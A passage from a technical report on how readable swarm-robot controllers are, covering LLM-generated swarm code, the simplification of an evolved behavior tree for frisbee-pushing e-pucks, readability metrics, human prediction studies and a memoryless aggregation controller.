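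```
def spread_out(robot):
    # Move away from neighbors, more slowly in a crowd
    near = robot.neighbors(within=0.5)
    speed = 0.12 - 0.03 * len(near)
    robot.face_away_from(near)
    robot.drive(speed)
```

The robot counts its neighbors within half a meter, turns to face away from them, and drives at a speed that depends on how many there are. It moves away at 9 cm a second with one neighbor and stops with four. With five, its speed becomes −3 cm a second, so it reverses into the group.

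Twenty robots spread evenly over 12 square meters have about 1.2 neighbors each, and the function works as its name suggests. In the same arena, 100 robots average about 6.5 neighbors each and tend to cluster. Even 20 robots will stay together if they all start within half a meter of one another, because each then has 19 neighbors.

The code is valid and could consist entirely of permitted functions, so checking for these might not reveal the mistake. A simulation that started with 20 well-separated robots would not reveal it either. The mistake is in the rule for a single robot, so a reader can find it by working through the rule with a few different numbers of neighbors. But the comment makes a reader less likely to find it, because it gives a reasonable explanation for the faulty line.

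A fixed list of actions reduces the risk of misleading names but does not remove it. People named the actions in a CommandSwarm tree, but the model can still put accurately named actions in the wrong order or under the wrong condition.

### What the checks catch

| System | Checks before the controller runs on the robots | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2Swarm | Syntax, security review by a model | A person watches a simulation |
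| GenSwarm | Syntax, review of each function by a model | A model watches a simulation, and researchers later measure the swarm outcome |
| Zhu and colleagues | None in the published procedure | Whether the swarm completes the mission |
| Nazzari and colleagues | Whether the code compiles | Comparison with hand-designed state machines, then live trials |
| CommandSwarm | Unsafe requests, syntax, permitted actions | Swarm success not scored |
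| Salfity and colleagues | Syntax, permitted skills and nodes, parameters | Success of a single robot |
| Li and colleagues | Whether each chosen action is on the list | Items the swarm delivers |

Automatic checks on the controller's text can detect malformed code, forbidden actions and wrong parameters, but they do not predict how the swarm will perform. LLM2Swarm and GenSwarm examine the simulated swarm during design, so they can correct some failures before the controller reaches real robots. The other swarm experiments that measure results use them to evaluate the method, not to decide whether a particular controller may run.

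A language model that could read a controller and predict what the swarm will do would save a lot of simulation. None of these experiments tests that ability directly. GenSwarm uses a language model to check whether a function meets a constraint, but does not report how often these checks agree with the swarm's later behavior.

Strobel and colleagues gave GPT-4o an easier task, in which it could see the result. They showed it a video of simulated robots moving at random and asked whether the robots were flocking successfully, and it answered that they were. This was one informal test of a model from 2024, so it is poor evidence about current models. A proper test would give a model the code, the number of robots and the arena, record its prediction, and check it against many runs of the swarm.

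## Simplifying and reading a finished controller

An evolved tree, unlike code from a language model, has no comments, and bloat can make it very long, so a person usually has to shorten it before reading it. Jones and colleagues shortened a tree from their frisbee experiment, and Jones gives the intermediate steps in his thesis.

### The experiment

Nine robots had to push a blue plastic frisbee west (left, if the arena is viewed as a map) in an arena 2 meters long and 1.5 meters wide. The score was the frisbee's average westward speed divided by the robots' top speed of 13 cm a second.

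The robots were e-pucks with an added graphics processor. A camera detected blue in the left, center or right third of its view, and proximity sensors detected walls and other robots up to 3 cm away. An external tracking system gave each robot its compass heading and the positions of neighbors within half a meter.

Each robot ran its own evolutionary search on board with 256 trees, scoring each tree by simulating one minute of the whole swarm's behavior. After every generation, the robot broadcast its best tree and replaced its eight worst with the best it had received from the others. Every two minutes, it loaded its best tree as its controller. Each of the 20 runs lasted 16 minutes, and together they took 3.9 million simulations.

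### Choosing a tree to read

Each robot ran seven trees in succession, so up to 1,260 trees ran in the real arena. To choose among them, Jones and colleagues took the 33 two-minute segments in which the real swarm scored above 0.1. For each, they measured how much the motors ran, how jerky the movement was, how many robots were pushing, how many were loitering nearby, and whether the robots at the frisbee faced the same way. They then grouped the segments by style using a self-organizing map, which places similar items in the same or neighboring cells of a grid.

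The run chosen for analysis had the highest score in simulation (0.299) and one of the highest in reality (0.2 in the last two minutes). Its nine robots ended up with only three different trees. A pairwise comparison showed that two of these behaved identically and differed only in branches that never ran. If those two are counted as one, tree 806768 controlled seven robots and tree 906737 controlled the other two. In simulation, replacing 806768 with 906737 on one robot after another gradually lowered the score from 0.27 to 0.23, so studying 806768 alone leaves out little. But 806768 was an unusually successful tree, and the analysis doesn't show how easily people could read a typical one.

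### From 134 nodes to 9

The simplification software first works out two things about each branch: whether it can change the robot's memory or motors, and whether it always succeeds or always fails. It then applies eight rules, including these:

- In a sequence, delete everything after a branch that always fails, because the robot never gets that far.
- In a selector, delete everything after a branch that always succeeds.
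- Delete a branch that changes nothing and always succeeds from a sequence, or one that changes nothing and always fails from a selector, unless it comes last.
- Replace a sequence or selector that has only one child with that child.

Here is a small constructed example:

```
sequence
    condition: frisbee ahead?
    selector
        always fail
        action: drive forward
    always fail
    action: turn left
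```

The robot can never turn left, so the software deletes that action. Deleting the selector's useless first child leaves only "drive forward", which then replaces the selector. Four of the seven nodes remain. The last "always fail" has to stay because it determines the result that the sequence returns to its parent. Since one deletion can make another possible, the software applies the rules repeatedly until nothing changes.

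The article on the experiment reports a reduction from 134 nodes to 9, or 93 percent. According to Jones's thesis, the automatic rules stopped at 20 nodes, and he removed another 11 by reasoning about what the tree stores and when. One branch only wrote values to the scratchpad, and another branch overwrote them before any node used them. Some nodes repeated a test that the robot had just passed. Another node stored a direction for a later motor command, but the robot's software always rejected that command because earlier nodes had already set the motors in the same control cycle.

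To check the result, Jones simulated nine robots for 60 seconds with the original tree and then with the reduced one. He logged every position, sensor reading and motor command, so any difference between the logs would have revealed a mistake. This is a strict test of about 5,400 decisions, but it covers only situations that arose in that minute. That limit hardly matters for the automatic rules, which preserve behavior by logic, but it matters more for the deletions made by hand.

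### What the reduced tree says

In plain words, the nine nodes are:

```
selector
    avoid obstacles
    selector
        sequence
            store the direction "39 degrees to the left"
            condition: frisbee straight ahead?
            set the sideways part of the goal
            set the forward part of the goal
        set the goal: stored direction + 12.3 × direction of frisbee
```

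"Avoid obstacles" counts as one node here, although it stands for a small tree that people wrote. The "goal" is an arrow that sets where the robot drives. The robot moves at full speed if the arrow's length is 1 or more, and turns on the spot if the arrow points backwards.

The tree therefore contains two behaviors, and the robot switches between them according to whether the frisbee is straight ahead. Let H be the angle between the robot's heading and west, counted as positive when the robot points to the left of west. If the frisbee is straight ahead, the goal is approximately:

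forward part = 20.7 × cos H

leftward part = 6.55 × sin H

This leaves out two terms that Jones and colleagues judged to be small. One depends on the frisbee's position in the camera image and never exceeds 0.32, and the other depends on the proximity sensors and reaches about 2 at most.

A robot that faces west with the frisbee in front of it has an H of 0, so it drives straight and pushes the frisbee west. A robot on the other side of the frisbee, facing east, has an H of 180 degrees. Its goal points directly backwards with no sideways part, so it stands still. Robots that reach the frisbee from random directions will therefore push it west more often than east, and a reader can work this out from the formula alone.

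The formula also shows that the westward push is unstable. A robot that points 10 degrees left of west has a goal 3.2 degrees further left, so it drifts off course until the frisbee is no longer straight ahead.

The second behavior then takes over. If the camera detects the frisbee, the robot steers towards it. If not, the frisbee term is zero and only the stored direction remains, so the robot drives in a leftward curve until the frisbee comes into view.

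### What took simulation to find

Jones and colleagues reasoned from these formulas that a robot slightly off course might switch back and forth between the two behaviors and move the frisbee west on average. They then simulated one robot that started about 6 degrees off. It switched rapidly for a while, then stayed in the second behavior and pushed the frisbee in a circle. It did not turn sharply enough to bring the frisbee back to the center of its view. How far a robot turns while pushing depends on the contact between robot and frisbee, which the tree does not describe. In this case, the formulas gave the right next action at each moment but were not enough to predict the robot's path.

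Simulation also showed how two robots side by side keep each other on course. When the frisbee drifted north, the robot on the north side spent more time in the second behavior, which brought the frisbee back. The robot on the south side did the same when the frisbee drifted south. The two evolved behaviors do not fully explain how the robots stayed on course, because the handwritten obstacle avoidance also contributed. The robots started 2.5 cm apart, close enough for their proximity sensors to detect each other, and avoidance kept turning them away from each other.

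The readable tree was still useful after the simulation had shown the pair holding its course, because it let the researchers see which behavior each robot was using and explain the correction. They did not try to predict the correction beforehand, which would have been harder.

They also checked that the pair was not just lucky by comparing the evolved tree with a simple one that drives forward and avoids obstacles. When two robots started behind the frisbee facing south, those running the simple tree pushed it south quite successfully, while those running the evolved tree turned the push west. They then ran each tree in 100,000 short simulations from random starting positions. Most runs with the simple tree scored close to zero. The evolved tree had a positive median score that fell only gradually as the robots started further from the frisbee.

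Jones and colleagues simulated swarms of 1 to 16 robots, with 1,000 runs for each size. Up to seven robots, the swarm scored higher than the combined total for the same number of robots working alone, which they regard as evidence of emergent cooperation. Beyond seven, the score levelled off at about 0.30 because there was only one frisbee to push and the robots could not go faster. Neither the threshold of seven nor the plateau appears in the tree.

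### Tuning four numbers

The short tree contains only four adjustable constants. Jones and colleagues tuned them by hand to help a lone robot push steadily while also raising the swarm's score:

| | Evolved | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways steering with the frisbee straight ahead | 6.55 | 2 |
| Forward drive with the frisbee straight ahead | 20.7 | 48 |
| Stored direction, to the left | 39° | 70.3° |
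| Pull towards a visible frisbee | 12.3 | 48 |
| Score of the swarm | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Score of a single robot | 0.039 | 0.12 |

The formulas suggest why this worked. When the robot points 10 degrees left of west, its goal is now only 0.4 degrees further left, instead of 3.2, so it should keep the frisbee in front of it for longer. The second behavior also became more even between left and right. The evolved robot steers about 20 degrees left for a frisbee on its left but only 15 degrees right for one on its right, while the tuned robot steers about 20 and 18 degrees.

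Both scores come from simulation. The difference for the swarm is statistically significant over 1,000 runs, but an algorithm adjusting the same four numbers might have done as well as tuning by hand, or better, and nobody compared the two. Reading the tree showed which four numbers mattered and what each one did. The idea of improving the lone robot came from the simulations, including those of tree 906737, whose robots pushed better alone.

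Jones reports that, with the tuned tree, performance no longer grew faster than the number of robots. The robots may still have been cooperating. A lone robot scored 0.12, so three robots would have needed more than 0.36 to beat proportional growth, but performance levelled off at about 0.30. The test makes a swarm look more cooperative when its members do badly alone, so it is a doubtful way to compare two controllers.

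### A checklist for readers

The frisbee trees contain most of the traps that a reader of an evolved controller is likely to meet. It is worth checking the following before describing what a controller does:

- **Branches that never run.** Reduction rules find many of these. A log of which nodes run can suggest others, but a branch that stays idle in one arena may run in another.
- **Variables that nothing sets.** If neither the tree nor a sensor ever writes to a variable, it keeps its starting value and is really a constant. The 20-node version of the frisbee tree used a scratchpad number like this. The opposite also happens, when a tree stores a value and overwrites it before using it.
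- **Constants that dominate an expression.** A reader can often ignore a small term, but should compare the terms over their whole range. In the frisbee tree, the sideways steering term is zero when the robot faces exactly west, so even a weak proximity reading could then decide which way the robot starts to turn.
- **Steps that run only once.** One tree from another run has a step that runs in the first tenth of a second and never again, because a sequence with memory then waits at the next step forever.
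- **What happens when nothing runs.** Jones's software resets the goal to zero in every control cycle, so a robot stops if no node sets it, much like the gathering robots whose trees had no "stop" action.
- **Behavior from outside the evolved part.** Obstacle avoidance had priority over everything the search produced, and the pair of robots relied on it.

The names of conditions also need checking. One condition available to the search, "frisbee on the left", should have covered directions from 9 to 171 degrees left of straight ahead. While writing his thesis, Jones discovered he had entered half the intended width, so the condition covered only about 50 to 130 degrees. The camera never reports the frisbee at more than 18.7 degrees, so the condition always failed. The matching condition for the right had the same fault, and a person who trusted the names would have misread any tree that contained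 either condition.

Tree 906737 behaves in a way that a reader cannot discover even by checking every node. The robot's software allows only one motor command per control cycle, and it marks the goal as unset with the special value "not a number". One node in this tree calculates a new goal from the old one before any other node has set it. Arithmetic with "not a number" gives "not a number" again, so the goal still counts as unset and a later node can set it too, though under the stated rule the software should have refused the later command. As a result, a robot that faces the frisbee alternates between two commands every tenth of a second. Jones could explain this because he had written the interpreter that runs the trees. A reader without that code would probably have got the robot's next action wrong.

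### When the leaves are neural networks

Reduction rules depend only on whether a leaf can change something and whether it always succeeds or fails, so they would work equally well on a tree whose leaves nobody can read. The frisbee tree's leaves are already hard to read because they are bits of arithmetic instead of named behaviors like "move towards the light", and interpreting nine nodes took several formulas.

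*AutoMoDe-Arlequin* (2020) uses probabilistic state machines whose states are neural networks. An evolutionary search produces the networks once, for no particular mission, and a second search assembles them into a state machine for each mission. This is meant to reduce the human work that goes into modules like those of Chocolate. A reader can still see from the arrows that, for example, a robot leaves state 2 when it reaches black floor, but cannot read what the robot does in state 2.

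Den Toom's state machines had the same problem, but every search produced new networks to describe. Because Arlequin reuses its networks, a team could study each one, describe it accurately and use that description for every later mission. The team would have to base the description on watching robots, since the goal that evolution rewarded may be a poor guide to what the network does, as it was for the "go to food" skill.

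Hasselmann describes a related method, Nata, that also automatically generates the conditions for changing state. It draws the states from a repertoire of networks produced by an evolutionary search that deliberately favours variety. A larger repertoire requires more descriptions. If the networks respond to other robots, watching one robot at a time will not be enough to write those descriptions.

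## Testing whether people can predict from what they read

A team can measure how readable a controller is by counting its parts or by asking people questions about it. Counting takes little effort and gives the same result every time. It shows, for example, that the frisbee tree shrank from 134 nodes to 9, but only tests with people can show whether such a reduction helps them predict what the robots will do.

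### Counting the parts

The most common size metrics give these results for the foraging controller from the start of the report:

| Metric | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | All inner nodes and leaves of the behavior tree | 5 |
| Depth | Levels from the root to the lowest leaf | 3 |
| Paths | Different routes that a tick can take through the tree | 2 |
| States | Named states in the state machine | 2 |
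| Transitions | Arrows from one state to another | 2 |
| Rules | If-then statements in the rule set | 4 |
| Conditions | Separate tests within those rules | 5 |
| Weights | Numbers in the neural network | 8 |

The robot is the same in every row, so these numbers don't show which form is easiest to read. They are useful only for comparing controllers of the same form, and even then they depend on how much each word covers. For example, the leaf "steer towards the light" covers the same behaviour as three rules in the rule set. Replacing it with separate branches for a lamp on the left, on the right and straight ahead would increase the tree from 5 nodes to 12.

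A state machine's transitions can increase faster than its states. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) measures readability by counting graphical elements as a robot gains skills. A state machine that can resume its task after an error has 4M + 2 listed transitions, where M is the number of skills. Allowing the robot to jump from any skill to any other adds M(M − 1) more, for a total of 42 transitions with five skills and 132 with ten.

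*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for a single prediction, which can be small even when the model is large. The drone researchers' decision trees had about 1,800 tests each, but a balanced tree of that size would reach an action after about 11. An investigator reconstructing one decision would need to follow only those tests, while a safety assessor who must rule out a certain action may have to check the whole tree. Lipton concludes that no form is readable in itself, since a long rule list or a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

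### Two controllers of equal size

In both of the following rule sets, the robot goes through all four rules at every time step. The variable m starts at 0.

**Controller A**

1. If on black floor, switch the buzzer on.
2. If on white floor, switch the buzzer off.
3. If not carrying food, drive straight.
4. If carrying food, steer towards the light.

**Controller B**

1. If on black floor, set m to 1.
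2. If on white floor, set m to 0.
3. If m is 0, drive straight.
4. If m is 1, steer towards the light.

Controllers A and B each have four rules, four conditions and four actions, and the robot drives the same way under both. Suppose a reader has to predict what the robot will do on gray floor when it has food. With controller A, the reader can find the answer directly in rule 4. With controller B, the reader has to work out that m records which colored floor the robot crossed last, that food comes from black floor, and that m must therefore be 1. Renaming m to "has food" would remove most of this difficulty without changing the number of rules, conditions or actions.

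Deleting rule 1 also affects the two controllers differently. Under controller A, the robot stops buzzing but delivers as much food as before. Under controller B, m stays at 0 and the robot never heads for the nest.

### A computer in place of the reader

Tests on people are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measurements that don't need human participants. They timed how long a program takes to choose one action and measured its size in bytes. These measurements correspond to Lipton's two meanings of simulatability, the work needed for one prediction and the size of the whole model.

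Researchers trained about 40,000 small controllers to imitate larger neural networks on simulated control tasks and video games. The small controllers were linear formulas, decision trees and compact networks. They then rewrote the controllers as plain Python with every multiplication and comparison written out, a step they call unfolding. Without unfolding, controllers of the same type got almost the same readability scores even when one had far more parameters than another.

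The trees were easier to read than the networks when measured by time, but a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by bytes. No form gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. For example, a network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at Pong.

Kohler and colleagues checked their measurements against the conclusions of earlier user studies, but did not test any readers themselves. Variable names don't affect how a computer runs a program, so their method would not detect a misleading one, a limitation that matters for evolved controllers. Controller B would take about as long to run as controller A. The method could still help a search algorithm screen thousands of candidates.

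Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, consider such substitutes most appropriate once tests on people have validated them. The evidence for size as a substitute is mixed. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were larger. It also cites Allahyari and Lavesson, who found that people sometimes thought larger models were easier to understand.

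### What slows readers down

Under Lipton's strictest definition, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tests that fit this idea. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and says what would have to change to get a different one. With the foraging robot, a forward question might give the light readings and ask which way the robot turns. A counterfactual question might ask which reading would have to change to make it turn the other way.

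Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used tests like these to find out which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analyzed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long. Participants read rules about what food or medicine suited an imaginary alien, so they could not rely on what they already knew. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right.

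The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often conditions were repeated. Their statistical estimates of the extra time needed for a correct answer were:

| Change | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out within the rules | 8 to 13 seconds |
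| One more repetition of the conditions | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |
| Asking about a changed fact instead of asking for a prediction | 9 to 21 seconds |

New concepts slowed readers much more than extra lines did. None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed. People were slower and made more mistakes on questions about a changed fact, which is a problem for designers, who mostly want to know what a change would do.

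The result for separately defined concepts is surprising, since programmers usually break complicated logic into named pieces. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Each question was also about a new alien, so participants had no chance to get used to a concept. An engineer who works with "steer towards the light" every day only has to learn it once. The scratchpad variables in evolved trees are more like the aliens' concepts, because their meanings can change with every run of the search.

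### Clear models and missed mistakes

People who can predict a model's output are not necessarily better at noticing when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and 3,800 people in total. The model was a linear formula that predicted New York apartment prices from either two or eight facts about each apartment. Participants saw either the formula or only its predictions. The two-fact and eight-fact versions gave the same rounded prices for almost all the apartments in the test.

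In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten example apartments and then received twelve new ones. For each new one, everyone except a comparison group with no model guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the true price. People who saw the formula with two facts guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the formula with eight facts guessed worse than people who saw no formula and had only the examples to go on. A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave the same result. Seeing the full rules can therefore make people's predictions worse if there is too much to take in.

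The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but only among people who weren't warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

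The participants were members of the public judging a pricing formula, so the result may not apply to engineers who read robot controllers. But a person checking the speed formula in the "spread out" function might be similarly distracted and not notice that all 20 robots start within half a meter of one another, which is when the function fails.

### Checking robot plans

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) used a task closer to robotics. They asked 62 people to check specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification lists what must be true and when, for example that a robot always stays away from its opponents and eventually brings home the flag. It does not set the robot's exact moves, so many plans can satisfy it. Any opposing robots stood still.

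Each participant judged 30 specifications, choosing one of three answers for each. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. It was invalid if no plan could satisfy it, or if at least one plan that satisfied it could lose.

On average, participants were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could have expected to score about 50 percent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the robots to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

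A reader of a swarm controller could make the same mistake by imagining one foraging robot finding food and bringing it home, and concluding that the controller works. To predict deliveries, the reader has to consider everything that could happen to 20 robots, including the runs in which they block one another.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, English translations or decision trees, though people tended to prefer the English. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, but all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but the 13 participants most familiar with it were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants as a whole were only slightly more confident when they were right.

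Asking readers whether they understand a controller is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which tested five methods of explaining a model's predictions on text and tables, also found that people's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how well it helped them predict the model's output. Researchers often skip such tests. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications of this type, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

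### The missing test for swarms

A limited search, which did not cover software engineering experiments on similar diagrams, found no experiment that measured how well people can predict a robot's behavior from its behavior tree or state machine. In a 2026 study, *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, participants watched a five-minute introduction to behavior trees and then built some under time pressure while the software recorded their actions and scores. The study measured how well people can build trees with the help of an interface, not how well they can predict what a finished tree will do.

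The search also found no experiment in which people read a swarm controller and forecast what the swarm would achieve. Again, it was too limited to show that none exists. Several studies come close, but their participants observed or steered the robots instead of reading their program:

- In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people guided a simulated swarm past hazards with a tablet. The researchers paused the task to ask questions about the situation.
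- In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), 50 online volunteers watched videos of flying robots and judged whether a fault had occurred.
- *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) cites a study of how the type of display affects operators' predictions of future swarm states. This is the closest match to the missing experiment, but its title refers to a display and not to a controller.

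Researchers can also mispredict how systems they designed themselves will behave. In *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017), people used a web browser to steer between 1 and 500 simulated particles, which had to push an object through a maze. The total force and maximum speed were the same regardless of the number of particles. The researchers expected completion times to fall as particles were added, but times were shortest with around 130. These particles were much simpler than robots with a behavior tree.

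### An experiment to fill the gap

The experiment would divide people at random into four groups:

| | No video | Video |
|---|---|---|
| **No code** | Briefing only | Briefing and video |
| **Code** | Briefing and code | Briefing, code and video |

The briefing describes the task, the original arena, and the robots' speed, sensors and obstacle reflex. "Code" means the controller in its readable form, with an explanation of how to read it. The video shows several full runs of 20 robots in the original arena. All groups get the same time to study their material. The briefing-only group is essential because people may forecast quite well from common sense.

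Everyone first answers ten questions about a single robot's next action, to show who has read the controller correctly. The team should keep the people who fail, since removing them would make the code look more helpful than it is, but it should also report separately on those who pass. If those who pass still forecast the swarm's behavior no better than the briefing-only group, then reading the controller correctly has not helped them.

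The main test consists of 24 forecasts about arenas and swarm sizes that the video doesn't show. Some arenas have a single food patch or a narrower nest, and the swarms range from 5 to 80 robots. A typical question is "How likely are 40 robots to deliver at least 60 items in 120 seconds?" The team should set the thresholds so that about half the events are likely to happen. Otherwise, people who tend to expect success could score well without understanding anything.

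For each question, the team runs 1,000 simulations and records f, the share of runs in which the event happens. If a person gives the event a probability of p, the average squared error is:

score = f × (1 − p)² + (1 − f) × p²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that the 40 robots will reach 60 items, but the robots do so in only 30 percent of the simulations. The reader's score is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50 percent gets a better score, 0.25. The best possible answer, 30 percent, scores 0.21 rather than zero because results vary from run to run and even a perfect forecaster can't know which runs will succeed. Readers get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

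The team can also use the forecasts to check for overconfidence. Readers are overconfident if events they rate at 80 percent happen in only 55 percent of simulations on average. After the last forecast, the team should ask each person how many of their 24 forecasts they think were on the correct side of 50 percent. If the code group expects 20 and gets 13, while the briefing-only group expects 13 and gets 13, then reading the controller has increased people's confidence without improving their forecasts.

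The number of participants needed depends on how much their scores vary. If individual averages have a standard deviation of 0.08, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 between two groups requires about 112 people per group, or roughly 450 across four groups. A small pilot could replace these guesses with measured values. Online volunteers could fill the groups cheaply, but a team that wants to know whether its own engineers can predict the swarm's behavior should test engineers, even if it can recruit only a few.

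The team should use several evolved trees, state machines and rule sets, because a single controller might be unusually easy or hard to predict. Some readers should get a version in which labels like "A1" replace the names of actions, to separate the value of the structure from the value of the designer's words. One controller should contain a known fault, such as the speed formula in "spread out", to test whether people who have read the code are better at noticing it.

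The team should also score a simple formula that assumes deliveries rise in proportion to the number of robots. The team can turn the formula's estimates into probabilities using the spread of results in the original arena. If people who have read the controller cannot beat this formula, they would do better to use it than rely on their reading.

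## Why correct reading of one robot's rules can mispredict the swarm

The gap between reading a controller and predicting the swarm is easiest to study in a controller that is almost impossible to misread. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, wanted robots to gather in one cluster on an open floor with no agreed meeting place. Their e-pucks have no memory and a single one-bit sensor, which reads 1 if another robot is straight ahead and 0 otherwise. The whole controller therefore consists of four wheel speeds, where 1 means full speed forwards (12.8 cm a second) and −1 means full speed backwards:

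| Sensor | Left wheel | Right wheel | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no robot ahead) | −0.7 | −1 | Backwards and clockwise around a circle of radius 14.45 cm, one lap in 8.3 seconds |
| 1 (robot ahead) | 1 | −1 | Clockwise on the spot, one turn in 1.25 seconds |

The last column follows from the two wheel speeds and the distance w between the wheels, which is 5.1 cm:

radius = (w / 2) × (right + left) / (right − left)

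A reader can use this table to predict a robot's every next action correctly and still mispredict what 40 of these robots will do. They gather into one cluster, even though neither row contains an instruction to approach anything. A reader could reasonably guess that the robots would circle forever, or that they would drift apart, since they only travel backwards.

Gauci and colleagues found the four numbers with a grid search. They tried 21 values from −1 to 1 for each number and simulated each of the 194,481 combinations 100 times, with ten robots and three simulated minutes per run. The score measured how spread out the robots were throughout the run, giving more weight to later moments. Turning on the spot when another robot was visible scored better than driving straight towards it, even though driving towards it seems the obvious way to gather.

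### Why two robots meet

The simplest case is one moving robot and one that stands still. As the moving robot backs around its circle, its line of sight sweeps across the floor. When the other robot comes into view, the moving robot stops travelling and turns on the spot until it has looked past the other one. This turn swings the center of its circle towards the other robot. If d is the distance from that center to the still robot, R is the radius of the circle and r is the radius of the still robot, then after the turn:

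new d = √(d² − 4Rr)

When R is 14.45 cm and r is 3.7 cm, a distance of 50 cm shrinks to 47.8 cm on the first lap. After at most ten laps, or 83 seconds, the circle is close enough for the robots to meet. A reader can predict this outcome without a simulation, but it takes some geometry. Gauci and colleagues used algebra software to simplify the formula.

They also published a proof for two moving robots, but Steinberg and Solovey found a gap in it (*Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, 2025). Two robots can back around the same circle at the same speed and never see each other. The robots failed to meet in 4.24 percent of simulations from 10,000 random starting positions. Changing −0.7 to −0.18 shrinks the circle's radius to 3.67 cm, slightly less than the robot's own radius, so two robots no longer fit on it. With this change, none of the 10,000 simulations failed,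 though Steinberg and Solovey have no proof that it always works.

They did prove that a more obvious controller always brings two robots together. Each robot turns on the spot until it sees the other, then drives straight ahead. Intuition is right about two robots, but the grid search found that driving straight at others works less well for ten.

### From two robots to a thousand

Gauci and colleagues had no proof for larger groups, but they tested them in experiments. They ran 100 simulations for each swarm size from 100 to 1,000 robots, in steps of 100, and every run ended with a single cluster. They then ran 30 trials with 40 real e-pucks in an arena of 4 by 2.25 meters. After 15 minutes, all 40 robots were in one cluster in 27 trials, and in two others the cluster was missing one robot. In the remaining trial, the robots had formed two clusters, which merged when the researchers let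 them run for about three more minutes.

The controller does not always work, although these results suggested that it might. In *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) proved that for every number of robots above three, there is a starting arrangement from which they never gather if they move exactly as instructed. Steinberg and Solovey then proved that if robots cannot slip or push one another, no choice of the four numbers works for every swarm size and every starting arrangement.

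For the original controller, they also proved that an even number of robots, four or more, can fail to gather from a random start in a large enough area. The proof guarantees only a very small probability of failure, so it does not conflict with the 1,000 successful simulations. The evidence that 40 robots will gather is strong but statistical.

### Other values of the same four numbers

Swapping the last two numbers makes a robot turn counterclockwise when it sees another. This turn immediately takes the other robot out of view, and the slower clockwise circling brings it back. The robot keeps alternating between these motions, facing the other robot as it backs away at about 9 cm a second. The plain-language summary "circle backwards, and turn on the spot when another robot is ahead" fits both controllers, but the original brings two robots together while the modified one drives them apart.

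Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, searched for everything that a swarm of these robots can do. Their search rewarded controllers for making the swarm behave differently from before, as measured by five quantities such as average speed and how spread out the robots were. It produced about 8,000 results with 30 simulated robots in a walled square. The researchers grouped these by computer, watched a typical example from each group, and identified five collective behaviors:

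- aggregation, in which the robots spiral into a cluster
- dispersal, in which they spiral away from one another
- cyclic pursuit, in which they form an evenly spaced, revolving circle
- milling, in which they chase one another around without forming a perfect circle, as some ants and fish do
- wall following, in which they spread out to the edge of the arena and slide along it

With other numbers, each robot circled without forming any collective pattern. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between behaviors are subjective. Swarms that mix two types of robot can form more patterns. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) reports 23, 18 of them new for robots this simple.

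Brown and colleagues wrote the controller as a neural network with four weights, while Gauci and colleagues wrote it as an if-then-else statement. With a one-bit sensor, either version reduces to a table with two rows, so a more readable form would not help anyone predict which of the five behaviors will appear.

### What the controller leaves out

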